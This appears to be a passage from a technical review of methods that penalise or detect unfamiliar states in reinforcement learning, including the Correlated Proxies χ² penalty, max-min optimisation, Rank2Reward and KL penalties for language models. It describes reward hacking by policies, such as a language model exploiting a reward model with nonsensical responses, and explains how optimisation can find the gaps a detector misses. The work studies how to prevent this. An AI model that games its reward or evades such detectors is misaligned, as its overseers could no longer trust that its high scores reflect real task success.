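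Random network distillation uses no reward labels, so in this limit the ensemble's variance can't depend on the labels either, only on which states the annotators labelled. Networks of practical size adapt their features to the labels, so their disagreement can contain more information. Still, measuring familiarity and examining the reward model differ less than they seem to. An ensemble may help mainly by providing a better measure of similarity between states than comparing pixels does.

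### Subtracting a prediction error from the reward

*From Curiosity to Caution* replaces the random network with the reward model itself. The task is to choose the best of $N$ responses that a language model has written to the same question. With a flawed reward model, a larger $N$ can make the choice worse, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response that exploits a flaw. The method works as follows:

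1. The language model writes responses to training questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. These serve as examples of typical responses.
2. The first ten layers of the reward model turn each question and response into a vector of features, $T(x,y)$.
3. A separate network, the predictor $P_\theta$, learns to output the same features. Training minimises the squared distance between $P_\theta(x,y)$ and $T(x,y)$.
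4. For a new question, the language model writes $N$ responses. The method computes the predicted reward and the predictor's error for each, and rescales both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
5. The method subtracts the error from the reward and picks the response with the highest result:

$$\hat r_{\text{LCB}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, \lVert P_\theta(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$$

The researchers tested it on new GSM8K questions, on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and on the varied reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard. The predictor had been trained only on GSM8K responses. The table shows the share of correct answers with 512 responses per question.

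| Basis for the choice | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Prediction error alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

The correction raises accuracy on GSM8K by almost ten points, but choosing the response with the smallest error and ignoring the reward does nearly as well. On the other two datasets, using the error alone is more accurate than combining it with the reward, and on BigBench-Hard it is twice as accurate.

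These results don't show that the prediction error identifies wrong rewards, because a language model's typical answers may be right more often than its strange ones. Choosing a typical answer would then help whatever the reward model predicts. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model was so misleading that giving its scores any weight hurt performance.

The format of the answers seems to explain part of the gain. Responses were supposed to give the final number after a special marker. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong response without the marker first out of 1,000, and the correction moved it to 996th. In another, the correction moved a short, correct and properly formatted response from 976th to first. The researchers note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some break the format, and that the prediction error filters those out. A rule that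 discards badly formatted responses might achieve some of the same improvement, but their baselines did not include one.

The choice of features made a large difference. With a random network as the target, the best accuracy at 512 responses was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features at the same weight. The researchers conclude that the features have to capture something relevant to the task. They didn't test features from a language model that had never been trained on rewards, so it is unclear whether reward training matters or any good language features would do.

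A more accurate predictor didn't improve the detector. Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the reconstruction error of simpler ones, but the final accuracy was 78% to 80% with them and 81% to 82% with the simpler ones. The researchers suggest that a predictor can become so good that it reproduces the features of unfamiliar responses too.

The method also provably helps in a simplified setting, but the proof assumes that rewards are wrong only in unfamiliar directions. For example, let each response be a pair of numbers $(y_1, y_2)$, where the true reward is $y_1$ and the learned reward is $y_1 + y_2$. Typical responses have $y_2 = 0$, and the prediction error grows with $|y_2|$. The learned reward gives (1, 3) a score of 4 and (2, 0) a score of 2, though (2, 0) is better. Subtracting a penalty of $|y_2|$ lowers the first score to 1 and leaves the second at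 2, so the better response scores higher. But if the reward model had learned the wrong sign for $y_1$, it would rank typical responses backwards, and the penalty would not help because it is zero for those responses.

### More disagreement closer to the data

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that reward models disagreed more as responses became more familiar, the opposite of what we would expect if distance from the training data made them uncertain. They trained a language model on AI-generated preferences between responses at three levels of caution, with higher levels keeping the model closer to its starting behaviour. They then trained each version further on GSM8K questions, using the average score from three reward models as the reward.

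The researchers measured familiarity as the distance between the reward model's features for each response and the average features of its training examples. This distance fell from 0.175 at the lowest level of caution to 0.163 at the highest, while the reward models' disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09. The researchers suggest that the disagreement comes from the narrow range of the cautious models' responses, not from the responses' distance to the training data.

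The evidence is thin because three settings would line up this perfectly by chance one time in six, and the distances differ by only 0.012. The distances were measured before the further training on GSM8K, but the disagreement is listed among the results of that training, so the two figures may describe different responses. An average is also a crude reference point because a response can be close to the average of many examples without being close to any of them.

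The paper's explanation is also inconsistent. Its conclusion attributes the effect to responses leaving the training distribution, but its measurements show them moving closer to it. It states that more caution makes the model's output less varied, but the derivation in its appendix implies the reverse, and the measured variety barely changed. The study therefore supports measuring distance and disagreement separately, but not expecting them to move in opposite directions.

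### What a model's features and confidence reveal

Li and colleagues object more broadly to detectors built from a model trained for another task. Such a model learns the features it needs for that task and may not learn those that would identify an unfamiliar input. A detector based on the model's features can find inputs with unusual features, and one based on its confidence can find inputs that are hard to label, but neither property is the same as coming from a different distribution.

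To measure how much information the features contain, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar images and outliers. This gave it information that no real detector would have. The features came from four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. On the more difficult outliers, even the oracle couldn't separate new examples cleanly. With the largest network they tried, which had learned from a huge collection of internet images, the error was still over 5%. They call this error irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might reduce it.

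Many features were also irrelevant to the outliers in question. Using only the most informative directions in the feature space improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But finding those directions requires examples of the outliers, and directions that helped detect one set of outliers made detection worse on others.

In one small experiment, a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. But the Mahalanobis distance on its features detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, and the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats.

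A network's confidence also fails to reliably separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. One network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks. Other networks were uncertain about familiar ImageNet photographs that showed several objects. Across 14 networks, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of outliers on average.

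Some of the changes that a reward model's features miss are harmless. If the features are the same with and without the blue cloth, the model gives the same reward in both cases, and that reward is right. Differences that affect the true reward but not the features are dangerous. Suppose all the annotated images show a solid block, and the policy finds a flat picture of the block that is easier to lift. If the reward model's features don't distinguish the picture from the block, a detector that uses the same features will fail to flag the wrong reward. A detector with its own features could catch the error, but it might also flag the cloth.

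Li and colleagues also tested whether outliers in the training data solve the problem. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unseen but often missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. Ruff and colleagues had a more encouraging result, with a classifier that needed only 64 outlier photographs. The result from Li and colleagues supports taking comparison data from the policy's own experience.

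Generative models don't depend on another task, but a better model of the familiar data isn't necessarily a better detector. Suppose familiar inputs follow $N(0,1)$ and outliers follow $N(2,1)$. The likelihood under the correct density separates them with an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar data badly, but its likelihood falls steadily from left to right, which gives the best possible AUROC of 0.92. It does better only because the outliers are shifted to the right.

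The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As they did so, the model fit familiar images less well but detected outliers steadily better. Miao and colleagues had found the reverse with InfoRM, where straight-line distance worked much worse than the Mahalanobis distance. The right distance measure evidently depends on both the features and the outliers.

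Training a model to be uncertain about outliers can also make its predictions less accurate. In *outlier exposure*, a classifier learns its usual task and is also trained to give every class the same probability when it sees an outlier. Li and colleagues applied this to a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network became better at detecting most kinds of new objects, though not handwritten digits, but its accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images, such as blurred or noisy ones. They point out that many users would rather have a model that classifies altered images correctly than one that flags them. A reward model trained this way might become uncertain about lifts above the blue tablecloth, even though it had scored them correctly before.

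## What happens when a policy is trained against the detector

Researchers usually test a detector on outliers collected independently of it. Policy training is a harder test because it steers the policy towards states that still earn high reward after filtering. Suppose a robot can reach 10,000 reward delusions and a detector flags 99.9% of them. That would be an excellent test result, but a policy that finds one of the remaining ten can collect a false reward at every step.

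### A fixed target and a moving one

A density model fitted to the annotated states stays the same throughout policy training. Suppose a small flaw in the density model puts the density at position 8 on the rail just above the threshold. If the reward model extends its straight line past the block, it predicts twice as much reward at 8 as at the block. Once the policy finds position 8, it can stay there for the rest of training.

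A classifier retrained on agent experience would correct this mistake. As the policy spends more time at position 8, that position fills the comparison data, the classifier's output there falls, and the reward disappears. But if engineers retrain only on recent experience, position 8 drops out of the comparison data after the policy leaves, and the classifier may start accepting it again. The policy can then return to position 8, and the cycle can repeat. Keeping old experience in a replay buffer makes this less likely.

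How engineers use a density model's likelihood also matters. If they add the log-likelihood to the reward, the robot might earn the most reward by covering the camera, because plain images tend to get high likelihoods. If they only require the likelihood to pass a threshold, the policy has no reason to raise it further once an image passes.

The evidence on optimising against fixed density models is limited and mixed. A density model helped Chang and colleagues' robot arm learn to open a microwave, but Kumar and colleagues' robot hand did badly when it chose movements by directly raising the likelihood. Researchers have tested retrained classifiers more, mostly as a way to keep a policy close to a known one.

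### A bound on the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measures familiarity relative to a *base policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. It uses the states that the base policy visits in place of the annotated states. The two sets have the same distribution if annotators scored states from the base policy.

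Let $\mu_\pi$ be the occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ over states and actions, and $J(\pi, R)$ the average of a reward $R$ over it. A *proxy* $\tilde R$ is any reward, learned or hand-written, that stands in for the true reward $R$. It is an $r$-correlated proxy if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

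where $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

This definition allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong in states that the base policy never visits. A learned reward meets the definition if it is accurate enough on the states the base policy does visit. If the mean squared error there is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least $1 - \varepsilon$. For example, an error of one fifth of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8.

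The main theorem gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward over the base policy. Let $G$ be that gain in units of $\sigma_R$, and let $g$ be the gain in proxy reward in units of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. Then

$$G \ge \frac{g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

The *χ² divergence*, written $\chi^2$ for short, measures how far the policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

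The divergence is 0 if the policy visits each state as often as the base policy does. If the policy stayed within the half of the base policy's experience with the highest proxy reward, it would visit those states twice as often as the base policy, and the divergence would be 1. If it stayed within the top fifth, the divergence would be 4.

The proof rescales the proxy and true rewards to $\tilde Z$ and $Z$, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The difference $\tilde Z - rZ$ is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, and its variance is $1 - r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy to the new one can raise the average of this difference by at most its standard deviation times the square root of the divergence, so at most this much of the proxy gain is false.

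Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the policy has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. With a divergence of 1, the bound is $(1 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$, so the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. With a divergence of 4, the bound is $(1 - 1.2)/0.8 = -0.25$, which does not guarantee any gain. The bound reaches zero at a divergence of about 2.8.

Maximising the bound amounts to maximising

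$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The bound is zero for the base policy, so a policy that maximises the bound can't have a lower true reward than the base policy. This doesn't guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where the bound never exceeds zero even though another policy would raise both rewards. Engineers also have to know the correlation, or at least not overestimate it. The theorem doesn't apply if the policy visits anything that the base policy never visits.

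### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

The divergence has no closed form, because the occupancy measure depends on how the environment responds to the policy's actions. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a discriminator $\hat d$ to separate the policy's experience from the base policy's, so that its output estimates the log of the density ratio, $\log(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}})$. Training repeats these steps:

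1. Run both policies and record the states and actions.
2. Update the discriminator on the two sets.
3. Estimate the divergence by averaging $e^{\hat d} - 1$ over the policy's experience.
4. Subtract $\lambda e^{\hat d(s,a)}/\sqrt{c}$ from the proxy reward of each state and action, where $c$ is the estimate from step 3.

5. Update the policy on the new reward.

The exponential makes the penalty very sensitive to errors in the discriminator's output. If that output is too low by 2, the penalty is about a seventh of what it should be. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues clip the discriminator's term in the reward, and they leave out the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate the divergence. Clipping also weakens the protection, because once the penalty reaches the limit, it stops growing even if the policy strays further.

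In one environment, they compared the discriminator's outputs with the exact log ratios and found a good match.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on proxies that policies are known to exploit:

- **Traffic:** self-driving cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The proxy is the average speed, but the true goal is short commutes. An exploiting policy stops a car on the on-ramp so that traffic on the highway can move faster.
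- **Pandemic:** the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- **Glucose:** the policy doses insulin for a simulated patient, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin before health.
- **Language model:** the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants in a small grid world. In one square, all the plants appear watered, so the proxy is high there and the true reward is not.

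They compared their penalty with *action penalties*, which compare the probabilities the two policies give each action in the states the new policy visits. They also tried KL divergence, which averages the log of the density ratio instead of the ratio. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
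|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| States, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
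| States and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than the base policy. In glucose control, penalising the χ² divergence over states and actions raised the true reward from −599.0 to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Penalising divergence over actions alone avoided most of that loss but gave −74.8, slightly worse than the base policy. In the pandemic task, the best penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward.

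Action penalties can fail because small changes in behaviour add up. In glucose control, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty of this general type can guarantee an improvement. In their counterexample, a policy can move from a good state to a bad one that the proxy overrates, but it can't move back. If the base policy has a 1% chance of leaving the good state at each step and the new policy has a 2% chance, the share of time spent in the good state falls from about a half to a third. This assumes a discount factor of 0.99, which gives later steps less weight.

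The results have some weaknesses as evidence about detectors. Only the language-model task has a learned reward function, and that task didn't need a discriminator. The researchers also used the true reward, which engineers wouldn't know, to choose the strength of each penalty, and the results depended heavily on that choice. In the traffic task, halving the best coefficient for the state-action χ² penalty raised the standard deviation across runs from 0.06 to 30.28, and quartering it gave a median of −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty.

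### Training against the worst possible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy. Their *max-min* method looks for the policy that does best under the worst of these. With $g$ defined as before, the guaranteed gain in true reward is

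$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) - g^2}$$

in standard deviations of the true reward. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, this guarantees a gain of 0.8, where the earlier bound guaranteed 0.5. With a divergence of 4, it gives −0.24 instead of −0.25. Both bounds are positive exactly when $g$ is positive and $g^2$ exceeds $(1-r^2)\chi^2$. The new bound therefore guarantees larger gains, but it doesn't certify any additional policies as better than the base policy.

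Liu and colleagues also found that the original method trained its discriminator too little. In the traffic task, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4 throughout policy training, which is about the loss of a discriminator that outputs a density ratio of 1 everywhere ($2 \ln 2 \approx 1.39$). With up to 200 passes over the data in each round, the loss fell below 0.2. Some of that drop may be due to memorisation, since the researchers tracked the loss during training.

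They repeated the original method with the longer discriminator training and compared both versions with max-min. The table gives the true reward, in thousands for glucose. The traffic scores use a different scale from those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 15.97 | 5.96 |
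| Original method | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 16.51 | 9.10 |
| Longer discriminator training | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | – | 7.96 |
| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 16.32 | 8.24 |

Training the discriminator longer helped in the pandemic task, where the original method did worse than the base policy. It made little difference to glucose control and reduced the true reward in the other two tasks. A more accurate discriminator doesn't necessarily produce a better policy, perhaps because stricter penalties also prevent useful changes. On the language-model task, using a cautious score from an ensemble of reward models gave 16.12, lower than the result with either penalty.

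The longer training did keep the policy closer to familiar states. In traffic, the share of experience that the discriminator classified as outside the base policy's range fell from 0.038% to 0.018%, and max-min reduced it to zero. Even small shares can matter, because the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong in such states. In glucose control and the pandemic task, the discriminator flagged no such states for any policy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been undertrained or unable to recognise rare events, so this is weak evidence that the policies stayed in familiar states.

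They also prove that the discriminator's average error shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, until it reaches a floor set by how finely the proof approximates the possible discriminators. Halving the sampling part of the bound takes 16 times as many samples. The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The network can represent the true density ratio exactly.
- The ratio always lies between two positive constants.
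- A finite set of functions approximates all the ratios that the network can represent.

The second assumption excludes the most dangerous case, in which the policy reaches states that the base policy never visits, making the ratio infinite. Liu and colleagues suggest enforcing this assumption by clipping the ratio or considering only states that the base policy visits.

The bound also has very large constants. If the ratio lies between 0.01 and 100, guaranteeing an average error below 1 with 95% confidence takes more than $10^{24}$ samples. An error of 1 is still large, because the average ratio under the base policy is only 1. Discriminators may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

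Max-min also depends heavily on the assumed correlation. In the tomato task, values from 0.2 to 0.6 gave true rewards between 6.65 and 8.24, while 0.1 and values from 0.7 to 0.9 gave at most 1.02. The researchers chose the value by estimated worst-case performance, which relies on the discriminator's estimates but, unlike the selection by Laidlaw and colleagues, doesn't require the true reward.

### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting a penalty

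*Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the reward by the classifier's odds. It learns the reward from videos of a task, assuming that each shows steady progress. A network is trained to predict which of two frames comes later, and then gives each state a progress score $p(s)$ between 0 and 1. Because the network was trained only on successful attempts, its scores for states outside those attempts can be badly wrong.

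Yang and colleagues start from a KL penalty. Let $d^\pi$ be the distribution of states that the policy visits and $d^e$ the distribution of states in the videos. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\log p(s)] - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(d^\pi \,\|\, d^e) = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\left[\log\left(p(s)\left(\frac{d^e(s)}{d^\pi(s)}\right)^{\alpha}\right)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A classifier $D$ trained to recognise video states supplies the density ratio through its odds, so the reward becomes

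$$\hat r(s) = \log p(s) + \alpha \log \frac{D(s)}{1-D(s)}$$

Multiplying the progress score by the odds is therefore the same as subtracting a KL penalty from the score's logarithm. If the policy could produce any distribution of states, the best one would be proportional to $d^e(s)\,p(s)^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the policy would visit a state with a score of 0.9 three times as often as a state with a score of 0.3 that is equally common in the videos. It would never visit a state absent from the videos, whatever its score.

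The next table shows what happens to a predicted reward of 1 at different odds that a state is familiar. It includes Xu and Denil's hard gate and leaves out the coefficients that scale each penalty.

| Odds of being familiar | Reward after the gate | Reward times odds | KL penalty to subtract | χ² penalty to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 |
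| 1 to 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 0 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 10,000 |

Multiplying an ordinary reward by the odds reduces it gradually, without the gate's sudden drop. But like the gate, it requires rewards that are never negative. A large enough error can also remain too high after the reduction. For example, a predicted reward of 1,000 at odds of 1 to 100 becomes 10, which is still more than a correct reward of 1 in an ordinary state. Rank2Reward avoids errors this large because its progress score can't exceed 1.

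In a two-dimensional maze test, the progress network was trained on 20 demonstrations and gave spuriously high scores to places they never reached. The classifier did little to correct this at first, because it gave higher values to the whole right half of the maze. After policy training had supplied examples of where the policy went, the classifier gave low values to places away from the demonstrations, and the combined reward no longer had the false peaks. A retrained classifier may therefore offer little protection early on, before the policy has made the relevant mistakes.

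On a real robot arm, Rank2Reward learned all six tasks, including opening a drawer and pushing an object around an obstacle. GAIL, which uses the classifier without the progress score, failed on three of them and left 60% of the objects on the table in a sweeping task. Both methods use the classifier, so this comparison shows only the value of the progress score. Yang and colleagues say their classifier is sensitive to changes in the background and this kind of adversarial training is hard to stabilise.

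### Language models, where the density is exact

A language model is an autoregressive model of text, so multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens (words or parts of words) gives the exact probability of the response. Engineers can calculate it under both the current model and the base model. For single-turn answers, the request comes from the same dataset whichever model responds, so its probability cancels out. The ratio of the two occupancy measures is then

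$$\frac{\mu_\pi(x,y)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(x,y)} = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

for a request $x$ and a response $y$. No discriminator is necessary, and an action penalty is the same as an occupancy penalty.

The base model serves as a fixed density model here, but the penalty compares the probability it assigns to a response with the probability the current model assigns. Rewarding only a high probability under the base model would favour very short responses, because each extra token lowers the response's total probability.

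The usual penalty in language-model training is the KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence takes the ratio of each response's probability under the current model to its probability before training, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the current model's responses. If training makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely, but it counts as only 9.8 in the average. The χ² divergence averages the ratio itself, so the same response counts as about 17,000.

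This difference matters most for rare responses with very high predicted rewards. Suppose the base model gives a nonsensical response with probability one in a million, and the reward model scores it 20 points above everything else. With a KL coefficient of 1, the best policy multiplies the response's relative probability by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and gives it 99.8% of the time. Under the square-root χ² penalty with the same coefficient, raising the response's probability by one percentage point would add 0.2 to the average predicted reward and 10 to the penalty, so the best policy leaves the probability unchanged. This is true for any χ² coefficient above about 0.02, while the KL coefficient would have to exceed about 1.45 to keep the nonsensical response below half of all responses.

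In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the χ² penalty had a smaller advantage. GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' responses with the base model's. Over five runs, models trained with the χ² penalty won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons (median 52.8%). With the KL penalty, the median was 51.5%, but one run won only 11.9% because the policy had exploited the reward model. The χ² penalty made training more reliable, but the typical improvement over the base model was slight.

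Exact probabilities are less useful when a language model works as an agent over many steps, running commands and reading the results. Many sequences of commands can produce the same set of files, and the results may depend partly on chance. The probability of reaching a given set of files is a sum over all these sequences, which is usually impossible to calculate. Engineers can still penalise changes in token probabilities, but small changes can add up over many steps, as they did in glucose control. To penalise the states the agent reaches, they would again need a discriminator to estimate the density ratio.

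Treating the entire transcript as the state would avoid this. The probabilities of the computer's replies would then cancel, and the ratio could again be calculated from the tokens. But two transcripts that leave identical files would count as different states. The divergence between transcripts is at least as large as the divergence between the resulting files, so this penalty would also discourage harmless changes in how the agent works.
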